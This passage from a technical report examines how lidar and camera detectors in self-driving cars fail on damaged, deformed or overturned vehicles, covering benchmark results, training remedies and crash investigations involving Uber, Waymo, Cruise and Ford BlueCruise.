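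$$\text{IoU} = \frac{4.6 - 0.9}{4.6 + 0.9} = \frac{3.7}{5.5} \approx 0.67,$$

and the detection counts as a failure. Smaller errors can have the same effect when they occur together. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and 1.6 metres high, a box that is off by 30 cm in length, 15 cm in width and 10 cm in height also has an IoU of 0.67. A box in the right place but turned by 17 degrees has an IoU of 0.69.

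When Lehner and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5, the AP of PointPillars on undamaged ordinary cars rose from 65.20 to 98.91. Their supplement also gives the number of cars without a matching box at each threshold, including the damaged ones. There are 11,657 ordinary cars in each condition:

| IoU needed to count as found | Undamaged cars not found | Damaged cars not found |
|---|---|---|
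| 0.7 | 3,086 (26.5%) | 4,887 (41.9%) |
| 0.5 | 118 (1.0%) | 266 (2.3%) |
| 0.1 | 110 (0.9%) | 172 (1.5%) |

About 95% of the damaged cars that count as failures at 0.7 therefore had a box that overlapped them fairly well. The pattern is even clearer for the rare models. Without any damage, their AP was only 34.14 at a threshold of 0.7, yet at 0.5 PointPillars missed just 64 of 11,811. Old cars differ in size and shape from those in KITTI, so the detector found them but drew boxes that did not fit.

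Damage still caused some real misses. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of ordinary cars missed more than doubled, from 118 to 266, even though they were at short range and in clear view.

The counts may also be too favourable, because they include boxes in which the detector had little confidence. In the scenes with damaged ordinary cars, PointPillars drew 4,550 boxes that matched no car even at a threshold of 0.1, or 28% of its boxes there. A driving system could not brake for all of these, so it would discard the least confident boxes and might lose some damaged cars with them. The AP of 98.91 suggests that it would lose few undamaged cars this way, since most of the false boxes must have ranked below the correct ones. The miss counts alone don't show whether it would also lose few damaged cars.

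### Training on deformed cars

Since real wrecks are scarce in training data, Lehner and colleagues deformed the intact cars in KITTI. Their method, 3D-VField, searches for small changes of shape that cause a detector to make errors, rather than imitating crashes, and then trains a new detector on cars with those changes.

In the first stage, the researchers take a trained PointPillars detector and leave it unchanged. They fill a standard car-sized box with a grid of 1,656 arrows, 20 cm apart. Each arrow tells nearby lidar points which way to move and how far. The researchers then adjust the arrows step by step to reduce

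$$L = -\sum_{q} \text{IoU}(q^*, q)\,\log(1 - s_q),$$

where $q$ is a box proposed by the detector with a confidence $s_q$ above 0.1, and $q^*$ is the true box. A box with a confidence of 0.9 adds 2.3 times its IoU to the total, while one with a confidence of 0.1 adds only 0.1 times its IoU. The total therefore falls when the detector becomes less sure of its well-placed boxes.

Three constraints keep the deformed cars plausible. The first is that points can move only along the line of sight from the sensor, as they would if the surface were dented. If an arrow is $v$ and the direction of the beam is $u$, with length 1, the point moves by

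$$r = (v \cdot u)\,u,$$

so an arrow at right angles to the beam has no effect. Each arrow is also limited to about 30 cm in any direction, and every point follows a blend of the two nearest arrows, which keeps the surface smooth. The same arrows apply to every car seen from a similar angle, so they can't exploit the quirks of a single example. The researchers learned separate sets of arrows for 12 viewing directions, with six versions of each.

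In the second stage, they train a new detector on KITTI and deform one randomly chosen car in each scene. When they deformed every car instead, the detector had no normal cars to train on, and its AP on ordinary KITTI scenes fell from 77.13 to 59.30.

Training with one deformed car per scene improved all three detectors on CrashD. For damaged ordinary cars, average precision (AP) rose from 43.67 to 52.87 with PointPillars, from 56.74 to 60.51 with Second and from 63.25 to 73.80 with Part-A2. At a threshold of 0.5, PointPillars missed 95 damaged cars, down from 266, and it drew far fewer false boxes. The method also helped on real scans from American roads in the Waymo Open Dataset, where Part-A2's AP rose from 49.76 to 56.08.

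However, detection of undamaged cars in CrashD improved too, so the method did not always reduce the effect of damage. The difference between undamaged and damaged cars shrank from 21.5 to 15.1 points for PointPillars and from 19.8 to 15.0 for Part-A2, but stayed at 16.0 for Second. The method seems to make detectors better at handling unfamiliar shapes in general, including those caused by damage.

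### The role of car size

A much simpler correction narrowed the gap more. Wang and colleagues had found that detectors trained in one country do badly in another, largely because the cars differ in size. The best-selling vehicle in the US was a pickup more than 5 metres long, while Germany's was a 4-metre Volkswagen Golf. PointRCNN trained on KITTI's German data had an AP of only 11.9 on the easiest cars in Waymo's American data. When they corrected the size of each detected box, without changing its position or direction, the AP rose to 77.1, because the detector had found most of the cars but drawn boxes sized for German ones.

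Their remedy is to work out the difference in average length, width and height between the two places, stretch or shrink the training cars by that amount, and train the detector a little longer. It needs only the average size of the local cars, which a developer could get from sales or registration figures. Lehner and colleagues applied it to PointPillars using the average car size in CrashD:

| Training of PointPillars | AP, undamaged | AP, damaged | Difference |
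|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65.20 | 43.67 | 21.53 |
| Learned deformations | 67.95 | 52.87 | 15.08 |
| Size correction | 79.42 | 72.59 | 6.83 |
| Both | 92.14 | 87.28 | 4.86 |

The size correction adds no damaged cars to the training data, yet it removes about two thirds of the difference in score between damaged and undamaged cars. This suggests that much of the original gap was not due to damage alone. A detector trained on KITTI draws boxes of the wrong size even for undamaged cars in CrashD, so many of those boxes only just pass. A dent that causes a slight further error makes a box with an IoU of 0.72 fail, but it doesn't affect the score when the size is right and the IoU is 0.9.

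Some of the narrowing may mean little, because two scores close to 100 can't be far apart. The test also favoured the correction, because the researchers knew the average size of the test cars. Even after both changes, damage still lowers AP, particularly for rare models, where it fell from 86.26 to 76.42. But damage should lower scores by considerably less than the 16 to 22 points in the original comparison if developers train the detector on the kinds of car it will meet.

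### Later work on deformed shapes

In *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (Lehner, Gasperini and colleagues, 2023), the learned deformations pull one corner of the car towards the sensor and push the opposite corner away in most viewing directions. The detector then predicts a rotated box, which lowers the IoU. The easiest way to make this detector fail was therefore to cause an error in its estimate of the car's direction. A real crash that caves in one front corner could plausibly have a similar effect.

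The same paper also tests Cylinder3D, a network that labels every lidar point as car, road, vegetation and so on. Because the network draws no boxes, making a car look rotated does not help to fool it, so the deformations had to make the points resemble something else. They reduced the IoU between the points labelled as car and the true car points from 96.02 to 62.59 (out of 100). In one example, the network labelled a deformed car as a mixture of vegetation, fence and car. Such an error is potentially more serious than a rotated box, although the researchers had designed these shapes to cause it.

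A vehicle's outline can also change without damage, as when a door opens or an articulated bus turns a corner. A real scene from Waymo's American data contains three large vehicles, including a pickup under tow and an SUV with an open door. Cylinder3D, trained on German data, failed to label any of the three correctly, but did better after training with deformed cars. The unusual shapes may not have been the main cause of the failure, because the Waymo data came from a different lidar with denser points.

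None of this work covers the most recent detectors. PointPillars, Second and Part-A2 date from 2018 to 2020, and the 2023 paper again used PointPillars and Part-A2 on CrashD. KITTI's training set is also small, at 3,712 scans. The CrashD scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a current production system would do.

Lehner and colleagues evaluated only the car class, as *MDT3D* (2023) points out, so their results don't show how crash damage affects the recognition of lorries. CrashD does contain vans, pickups, trucks and buses, but only as the vehicles that strike the others. A crushed trailer could be harder to recognise than a crushed car, or easier because of its size.

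### Damaged cars in photographs

Cameras can use cues that the lidar detectors above do not, such as paint, windows, lights and number plates. Many of these survive a crash, so cameras may cope better with damage. Very little research tests this directly. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found no benchmark of damaged vehicles filmed by dashcams or surveillance cameras. The public datasets it lists consist of mobile phone photographs.

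Most work on damaged cars is for insurers, who want to assess the damage and already know where the car is. Wang, Li and Wu (2022), in *CarDD*, collected 4,000 photographs and marked more than 9,000 areas of damage, such as dents, scratches, broken lamps and flat tyres. They assert that models trained on undamaged vehicles no longer work on damaged ones, but they tested how well networks find the damage, not the car. They also left out of the labelled set the pictures that would have been most useful for self-driving, those of smashed and burned cars, because these did not fit their six types of damage.

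*MRAG-BENCH* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about pictures, including a group of questions about deformed objects that uses pictures of damaged cars. GPT-4 Turbo answered 47.06% of these questions correctly and LLaVA-OneVision 53.92%, where guessing would score about 25%. These low scores probably have little to do with self-driving. Hu, Gu and colleagues collected the pictures by make and model, which suggests that the task is to identify the make and model of each car. A model that confuses a wrecked Honda with a wrecked Toyota has still recognised a car. People scored only 38.47% on the benchmark as a whole before they saw reference pictures, so it mainly tests specialist knowledge. The models tested are also now old.

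A larger collection of real wrecks comes from US crash investigators. In *From Wrecks to Wisdom*, Valach, Diviš and Gruber (2026) used photographs from about 17,500 crashes to build a network that works out how a crash happened. They used 15,200 of the crashes for training and the rest for validation and testing. The network takes up to nine views of a vehicle and estimates details such as which side was hit and how much the vehicle's velocity changed. It identified the damaged side correctly in about 92% of cases, whereas always choosing the most common answer would be right in about 65%. Its estimate of the direction of the force was off by 14 degrees on average. A neural network trained on enough wrecks can therefore extract detailed information from crash damage.

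This does not show that a detector trained on ordinary traffic would detect the wreck. Valach and colleagues used such a detector, YOLOv8s, only to filter their photographs, keeping those in which it found a sufficiently large vehicle. The filter therefore removed any wreck that the detector missed, along with the irrelevant close-ups, and Valach and colleagues report no detection rate.

Researchers could estimate how often a common detector misses a real wreck in a photograph by checking which of the discarded pictures show a whole vehicle. Measuring the miss rate in driving would still require footage of crashed vehicles taken from approaching cars, at the distances where those cars have to brake.

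## How a recognition error becomes a driving error

A detector's mistake causes harm only through its effect on how the car drives. A bounding box half a metre too long may fail a benchmark without changing the car's path, while failing to detect a vehicle in the same lane can cause a crash. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises the standard detection and tracking scores for treating all errors equally. It proposes estimating how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision after each error.

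The simplest version of this idea is to work out how hard the car has to brake. To stop for a stationary object, a car that travels at speed $v$ and starts braking at distance $d$ must slow down at a rate of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}.$$

A recognition error can make an easy situation dangerous even if it only delays the car's response. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), a car that starts braking 100 metres from an obstacle must decelerate at 2 m/s² to stop in time, which is ordinary braking. If it starts at 25 metres, it must decelerate at 8 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

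### Missed detections

If the detector never reports a vehicle, the tracker can't follow it, the prediction module can't forecast its motion, and the planner treats the road as clear unless another part of the system detects the obstacle without identifying it.

Often the detector finds the vehicle in some frames and misses it in others. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they confirm an object, so that one false alarm does not make the car brake. Suppose a tracker needs three detections in a row, and the detector finds an overturned truck in a share $p$ of the frames, each independent of the others. The average wait, in frames, is

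$$N = \frac{1 - p^3}{(1 - p)\,p^3}.$$

For $p = 0.9$, the average wait is 3.7 frames, or about 0.4 seconds at ten frames a second. For $p = 0.5$, it is 14 frames, or 1.4 seconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second travels 42 metres. A truck looks almost the same from one frame to the next, so real misses are not independent, and the actual wait could be much shorter or longer.

A detector can also lose a vehicle it has been tracking. The tracker then extrapolates from the last known speed, which works well for a vehicle that keeps moving steadily but badly in a crash, when a vehicle's shape and speed change together. If a car hits a barrier at 25 metres per second and stops almost at once, half a second of extrapolation puts it about 12 metres beyond its real position. Once the tracker deletes the old track, the next detection starts a new one with no history, so the system has to estimate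 the vehicle's speed again. Some braking systems also require more evidence for a stationary vehicle than for a moving one, which adds to the delay.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label causes harm mainly in the prediction module. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists misclassification among the errors that can degrade prediction, along with misplaced bounding boxes and tracks that switch from one object to another.

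Companies rarely publish how their software uses labels. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* documents the rules used by Uber's former self-driving division, because one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It generally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of driving along that lane, and forecast the vehicle's path from this goal and its past positions. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the test car's path.

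Under these rules, wrongly labelling an overturned truck "other" could do little harm, because the software would correctly forecast that the truck stays where it is. The correct label, "vehicle", could produce a worse forecast, because the software would assign the truck the goal of driving along the lane, and only the truck's unchanging position would be evidence against that goal.

Wrong labels are more dangerous when the object is moving. In the experiments on deformed cars, one network labelled parts of a car as vegetation and fence. A planner that treats vegetation as fixed scenery would not predict that a damaged car could roll into its lane.

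### Wrong direction or size

An error in a vehicle's direction can start small and grow as the forecast looks further ahead. As an illustration, suppose a vehicle is moving at 10 metres per second and the detector's estimate of its heading is wrong by 15 degrees. If the prediction module moves the vehicle along that heading, the sideways error after 2 seconds is

$$v\,t \sin(\Delta\theta) = 10 \times 2 \times \sin 15^\circ \approx 5.2 \text{ metres}.$$

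That is more than the width of a lane. After half a second, the error is only 1.3 metres. The calculation assumes that the module relies on the heading alone. A tracker that has followed the vehicle for about a second can also estimate the direction of travel from successive positions, which would remove most of the error.

Heading errors like this hardly affect standard detection scores. For a typical car, a box turned by 15 degrees still passes the strict IoU threshold of 0.7, and a box that faces exactly backwards scores the same as one with the correct heading. In *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019) call accurate heading critical for tracking and prediction, so they introduced a variant of AP for the Waymo Open Dataset that weights each correct detection by the accuracy of its heading. On a scale where a perfect heading earns full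 credit and a reversed one earns none, an error of 15 degrees loses about 8% of the credit.

A heading error also matters more if it persists. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models the output of perception as the true surroundings plus an error, and focuses on random noise, bias and sudden jumps. Trackers handle random noise well because it averages out. If ten independent measurements are each typically 15 degrees off, their average is typically about 5 degrees off. But if the detector is 15 degrees off in the same direction every time, averaging doesn't help. An oddly shaped or oddly placed vehicle is likely to cause this kind of bias, since the detector gets nearly the same misleading view in every frame.

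Size errors have a more limited effect. If the bounding box extends half a metre beyond the back of a crushed car, a car approaching from behind stops half a metre early. A box that is too small is worse, because the planner may pass too close to a bent door or an open tailgate that sticks out of it.

Some planners are sensitive even to small errors. *EMPERROR* (2024) describes a model that generates detection errors like those of three modern camera-based detectors. The researchers used it to test a planner trained to imitate human driving, and found that minor, plausible errors could make it drive unsafely. They searched for rare errors that cause unsafe driving, so the result does not show how often this would happen on the road.

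### Boxes with only a heading angle

Even when a detector recognises an overturned vehicle, the usual seven-number box can't record how it is lying, because the only angle it includes is the heading, or yaw. The survey *3D Object Detection from Images for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that most work on driving considers only this angle.

Several major datasets also use boxes that rotate only in yaw. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) lists yaw as the only angle of a nuScenes box. Waymo's *Perception* documentation for its open dataset specifies boxes with "zero pitch and zero roll". The label files of *Boreas* (2022) also give yaw as the only angle.

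What such a box loses depends on how the vehicle is lying:

- If a car is on its roof, an upright box fits it perfectly. The description is then the same as for a car standing on its wheels.
- If a car is on its side, the person labelling it can swap the width and the height. The box fits, but it describes an unusually tall, narrow car.
- If a car is leaning at 45 degrees, no upright box fits. For a car 4 metres long, 2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, the smallest one is about 2.5 metres wide and 2.5 metres high, with twice the volume of the true box.

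Fong and colleagues explain that in nuScenes, an object's labelled size and class also stay the same throughout its track, and only its position, orientation and attributes can change. If a car tips onto its side during a recording, no single set of dimensions fits it both before and after.

An upright bounding box is often good enough to avoid hitting a stationary wreck, because it still covers roughly the right part of the road. The error matters more for prediction. If the prediction module receives only a label, a box and a speed of zero, it can't distinguish a car on its roof from a car waiting at a traffic light, so a self-driving car might queue behind a wreck that can't drive away.

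Some datasets record yaw, pitch and roll. *Cityscapes 3D* (Gählert, Jourdan and colleagues, 2020) labels all three and also scores detectors on pitch and roll. It shows a nuScenes example in which the boxes line up poorly with the vehicles in the image because pitch and roll are missing. *Vision meets mmWave Radar* (2023) also uses all three angles for its CRUW3D dataset. Both papers added pitch and roll because of sloping streets, so their datasets may contain few or no overturned vehicles. A detector trained on these datasets could output a roll of 90 degrees, but its training data might not include any examples of one.

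We also can't tell from public datasets what companies use inside their cars. Waymo, for example, may use a richer description in its taxis than in its public dataset.

### The pickup towed backwards

On 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight along a centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the traffic lane to the right. The first Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car then hit the pickup. Both cars were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt.

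A towed vehicle normally follows the vehicle in front of it, but the turned wheels on this pickup's rearmost axle steered it out to one side for as long as the tow truck kept moving. These were presumably its front wheels, since the pickup was facing backwards. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, which caused the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly.

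Waymo has not published the path that its software predicted. The recall report stresses that the pickup was "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle", which suggests that the software may have expected it to swing back into line. The size of such an error is easy to estimate. Gählert and colleagues use 5.3 by 1.92 metres as the typical dimensions of a pickup. In line with the tow truck, a pickup of that size takes up 1.9 metres of the road's width. At an angle of 15 degrees, it takes up

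$$5.3 \sin 15^\circ + 1.92 \cos 15^\circ \approx 3.2 \text{ metres}.$$

A planner that expected the pickup to straighten out would therefore leave 1.3 metres too little room. The 15-degree angle is again illustrative, since Waymo does not give the real one.

Waymo does not mention a missed detection or a wrong label in either of its accounts, and a correct label would not have been enough to prevent the collisions. The label "pickup" does not indicate which way the vehicle will move. Even the label "towed vehicle" could have led to the wrong forecast, because most towed vehicles line up behind the tow truck. The software needed to give more weight to the pickup's observed motion than to the way such vehicles usually move.

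The only unusual thing about the pickup's orientation was that it didn't match the direction of travel. The view of the pickup was familiar, and because it was upright, a bounding box that records only heading could have represented its orientation.

Waymo began installing new software on 20 December and had updated the whole fleet by 12 January. It filed the recall in February 2024 for 444 driving systems, all of which already had the update. Neither account explains what the update changed, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo fixed its predictions only for towed vehicles or for any vehicle that isn't moving in the direction it faces.

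Waymo calls the situation exceptionally rare, which is plausible, but the second collision shows why that is only partly reassuring. All the cars in a fleet that run the same software are likely to fail in the same way, whereas human drivers differ, so one driver's mistake doesn't mean the next will repeat it.

### The articulated bus

An articulated bus has two sections connected by a flexible joint, so when the bus bends, a single box around it includes a lot of empty road. Gählert and colleagues avoid this by drawing a separate box around each section. But a system that treats the sections separately also has to predict how they move together, and an error in this prediction caused a collision for Cruise, then General Motors' driverless taxi company.

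Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes how a Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco on 23 March 2023, at about 10 mph and without injuring anyone. The bus was pulling out from a stop as the car approached. The car's system first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section completely hid the front one as the bus moved into the car's lane. When the bus then slowed down, the system wrongly determined that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late.

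A short lapse can cause such a collision. Suppose a car is following a bus at the same speed and the bus starts to brake at 2 m/s². If the car does not react for two seconds, the gap shrinks by 4 metres, and by then the car is closing at 4 metres per second, or 9 mph.

Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* explains that the company's car had recognised that the bus could bend. This correct label contributed to the error. Software that treated the bus as one rigid object might have braked sooner, because it would have had only the slowing rear section to go on. Better shape recognition would not have helped. The bus's shape mattered only because one section could hide the other, and the software wrongly relied on its forecast for the hidden front section over its measurement of the visible rear section.

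Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, so the faulty software had been in use for ten weeks when the crash happened. The company installed a corrected version across the fleet on 25 March, two days after the crash, and later filed a recall covering 300 driving systems. It says the new software performs significantly better near articulated vehicles but gives no technical details. Its simulations suggested that a collision was very unlikely even in similar conditions, because the bus had to brake just as its front section disappeared from view. Cruise's cars had driven more than a million miles without a driver by then, and the company reported no other collision of this kind.

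### Labels that keep changing

The Uber crash shows what can happen when a system detects an object early but keeps changing its label. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph with a safety operator behind the wheel. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the system labelled her and where it predicted she would go:

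| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
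| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. Without them, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. It had been detecting her for more than four seconds before it identified the danger. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers nearly 6 metres in four seconds, more than the width of a lane.

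Keeping the label constant would not have been enough if the label was wrong. Whenever the system kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" from one reading to the next, it predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it gave to vehicles and bicycles there. It never labelled her as a pedestrian. Doing so continuously might have helped, because the software could then predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, even though it did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk.

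The delay meant the car had to brake much harder to stop in time. When the radar first detected the pedestrian, the car was about 107 metres away and needed to slow down at only 1.8 m/s². At 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres remained, and stopping would have taken more than 8 m/s². Uber had limited automatic braking to a maximum of 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum.

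Two further design decisions removed the remaining chance of a slower impact. To avoid braking hard for false alarms, the software delayed its response for one second after it recognised an emergency. After that second, if braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, it only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, killing her.

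The NTSB found that the crash was probably caused by the operator failing to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. An attentive operator, it concluded, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The recognition failure was therefore one of several causes, although Uber should have anticipated it. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators they had encountered people crossing outside crosswalks.

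This case has the weakest connection to unusual viewpoints. The object was a person with a bicycle, not a vehicle, and the NTSB did not establish why the labels kept changing. A person walking beside a bicycle has an unusual combined outline, which may have contributed.

The mechanism could still affect damaged and overturned vehicles, because when several labels fit an object about equally badly, a small change in the view can change which one scores highest. Losing the motion history would matter little for a truck lying still on its side, since the default forecast that it stays where it is would be right. That forecast would be wrong for a wreck that is still sliding or rolling, as it was in Tempe.

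Uber changed each part of this chain before it resumed testing in December 2018. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed, and it considered that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of a collision, and let the braking build up four times as fast. It also kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking on during automated driving. Uber had disabled that system before the crash, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

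Uber replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version correctly identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to prevent the collision. Because this version combined several changes, the simulation does not show how much of the improvement came from keeping the motion history. Volvo separately simulated its emergency braking in 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

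## Stopped and overturned vehicles on fast roads

The vehicles that driver assistance fails to brake for on motorways are often upright and undamaged but stationary. An overturned truck is usually stationary too, so a crash into one does not prove that the car failed to recognise a truck on its side. The car might also have hit an upright truck parked in the same place.

### Why stationary vehicles are hard to detect

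Radar measures how fast an object is approaching the car. If the car is travelling at speed $v$, a fixed object at an angle $\theta$ from its direction of travel approaches at

$$v_{\text{closing}} = v\cos\theta.$$

For objects close to the car's path, the cosine is nearly 1. If the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, a stopped car, a road sign and a bridge therefore all approach at about 30 metres per second, while a car driving ahead at 25 approaches at only 5 and is easy to distinguish. A bridge is hard to distinguish from a stopped car by its height, because a bridge 5 metres above the radar is less than 2 degrees above the horizontal at 150 metres, and many car radars measure vertical angles poorly. The NTSB names overpasses and bridge abutments as typical causes of false radar detections.

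Fixed objects also vastly outnumber stopped vehicles. Suppose a car passes 100,000 signs, bridges and barriers for every stopped vehicle it meets in its lane. If it misclassifies one in 10,000 of these objects as a stopped vehicle, it gets ten false alarms for every real hazard.

Designers require more evidence before a car brakes for something stationary, because needless braking can also kill. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports that one of them, a Model 3, was hit from behind by another vehicle on a freeway in Mesa. Tesla redacted the reasons they stopped, so outsiders can't tell whether a false alarm stopped either car.

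The adaptive cruise control in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E is a well-documented example of the resulting rules. It keeps a set speed and slows for traffic ahead, but Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the Mach-E is travelling above 65 mph, even if the sensors have detected them. The rule applies only to vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving, so it does not cover a car that stops in view. Ford told the NTSB that it wanted to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges, and that the risk of picking the wrong target rises with distance. The owner's manual does not mention the rule.

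At 65 mph, a car braking at a comfortable 2 m/s² needs 211 metres to stop, so its cruise control would have to identify a stopped vehicle from more than 200 metres away. Emergency braking at 8 m/s² needs only 53 metres, so the sensors have more time to identify the vehicle and can do so from a shorter distance.

The Mach-E's AEB stays active above 65 mph, but it brakes only when the combined radar and camera data reach the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. At motorway speeds, any automatic braking for a vehicle that was already stationary when it came into view therefore happens at the last moment, rather than early and gently.

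### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

In early 2024, two Ford Mach-Es hit stationary cars while BlueCruise, the company's hands-free driver assistance, was steering and controlling their speed. Neither the Mach-Es nor their drivers braked or swerved.

The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on 24 February. A Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, and the Honda's driver died. The impact threw the Honda onto its roof on the left shoulder, so failing to brake for an upright vehicle can leave it overturned.

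The second happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph hit a Hyundai Elantra, which had probably stopped to help a disabled Toyota Prius in the left lane. The drivers of both stationary cars died.

The Mach-E in Philadelphia recorded what its combined radar and camera system reported in the last two seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle reported ahead | Confidence (0 to 5) |
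|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | Moving, 71 metres ahead and about 5 metres to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | Stationary, 15 metres ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | Stationary, 8 metres ahead | 0 |

The moving vehicle was probably another car that had just swerved around the Elantra. For about the next second, the Mach-E closed from about 50 metres to about 20 without reporting the Elantra, although a forward-camera image from one second before impact shows a car in the lane. The camera system registered no threat, so investigators think the detection at 0.4 seconds came from the radar.

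By then, the zero confidence made little difference, because braking at full force for the remaining 0.4 seconds would have cut the car's speed by only about 9 mph. The system requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

The Elantra stood towards the left of its lane. Damage to the driver's door suggests that the door was open, and the camera image shows what looks like a person beside the car. These details could have made the car harder to recognise, but the NTSB does not attribute the low confidence to them.

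Ford told investigators that it would not expect any current radar-and-camera system to reach the confidence needed to brake at night and at such speeds. Ford has an interest in presenting the failure as an industry-wide limit, and the NTSB did not test other cars to check this. It did find that the crash conditions went beyond those tested at the time. The US government's rating programme tested AEB against a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, and its European counterpart at up to 50 mph. The Mach-E had done well in both. A later US standard covers higher speeds.

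AEB can save lives even when it starts too late to prevent a collision. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 62 mph can just stop if it brakes at full force from 146 feet (45 metres) away from an obstacle. A car travelling at 74 mph that starts braking at the same point hits the obstacle at about 39 mph. In a rear-end crash, slowing from 74 to 39 mph before impact reduces the probability of a serious or fatal injury from roughly 76% to less than 1%.

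### The drivers' part in the crashes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, it attributed that failure to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor.

It blamed the Philadelphia crash on alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, together with distraction, probably by a phone, and overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the car's speed and Ford letting BlueCruise exceed the speed limit as contributing factors, but not the failure to detect the Elantra.

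The evidence against the San Antonio driver is strong. Drivers had a clear line of sight to the Honda from about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, away, and the driver of a car ahead had changed lanes in time. The Mach-E's driver looked at the road for only about one of the last five seconds.

The driver in Philadelphia had less time, at most about 5 seconds at her speed, and the car that swerved may have blocked her view for part of that time. Her estimated blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. The driver-monitoring camera nevertheless classed her as attentive, with high confidence, because she was facing forward, but she was probably looking at a phone held in front of the windscreen.

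Drivers who are watching the road can also miss rare hazards. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed sudden, obvious ones in 57% of trials. So in Level 2 driving, the software needs strong evidence before it brakes for a stopped vehicle, and the driver supervising it hardly ever expects to see one.

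### What an unusual pose could add

The Honda and the Elantra were both upright, so these crashes provide no direct evidence about overturned vehicles. It is reasonable to infer that an unusual pose would lower the car's confidence further.

Rotation most likely affects braking through the camera. If AEB requires the camera and radar to agree, a low-confidence camera detection of a rotated vehicle could prevent braking even when the radar detects the object clearly. The problem would be worst at long range, where the vehicle also appears small in the image, because rotation and small size compound each other.

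Darkness would probably make this worse. According to Ford's manual, the Mach-E has limited ability to detect vehicles without tail lights at night. When a truck has overturned across the road, its roof or underside faces approaching traffic and its tail lights point to one side.

Overturning could strengthen or weaken the radar signal a truck reflects. A large flat surface reflects radio waves much like a mirror, so the roof of the truck's cargo box may return a very strong signal if it faces the car squarely and a weak one if it is turned by a few degrees.

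However, a vehicle's unusual pose can cause a crash only if the approaching car would have braked for the same vehicle upright. The confidence level in Philadelphia was already zero, so it could not have been lower if the Elantra had been on its side. Perfect recognition also would not change how the Mach-E's cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle when the Mach-E is travelling above 65 mph. An unusual pose should matter most in daylight and at moderate speeds, where these systems can often handle an ordinary stopped car.

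### The overturned truck in Taiwan

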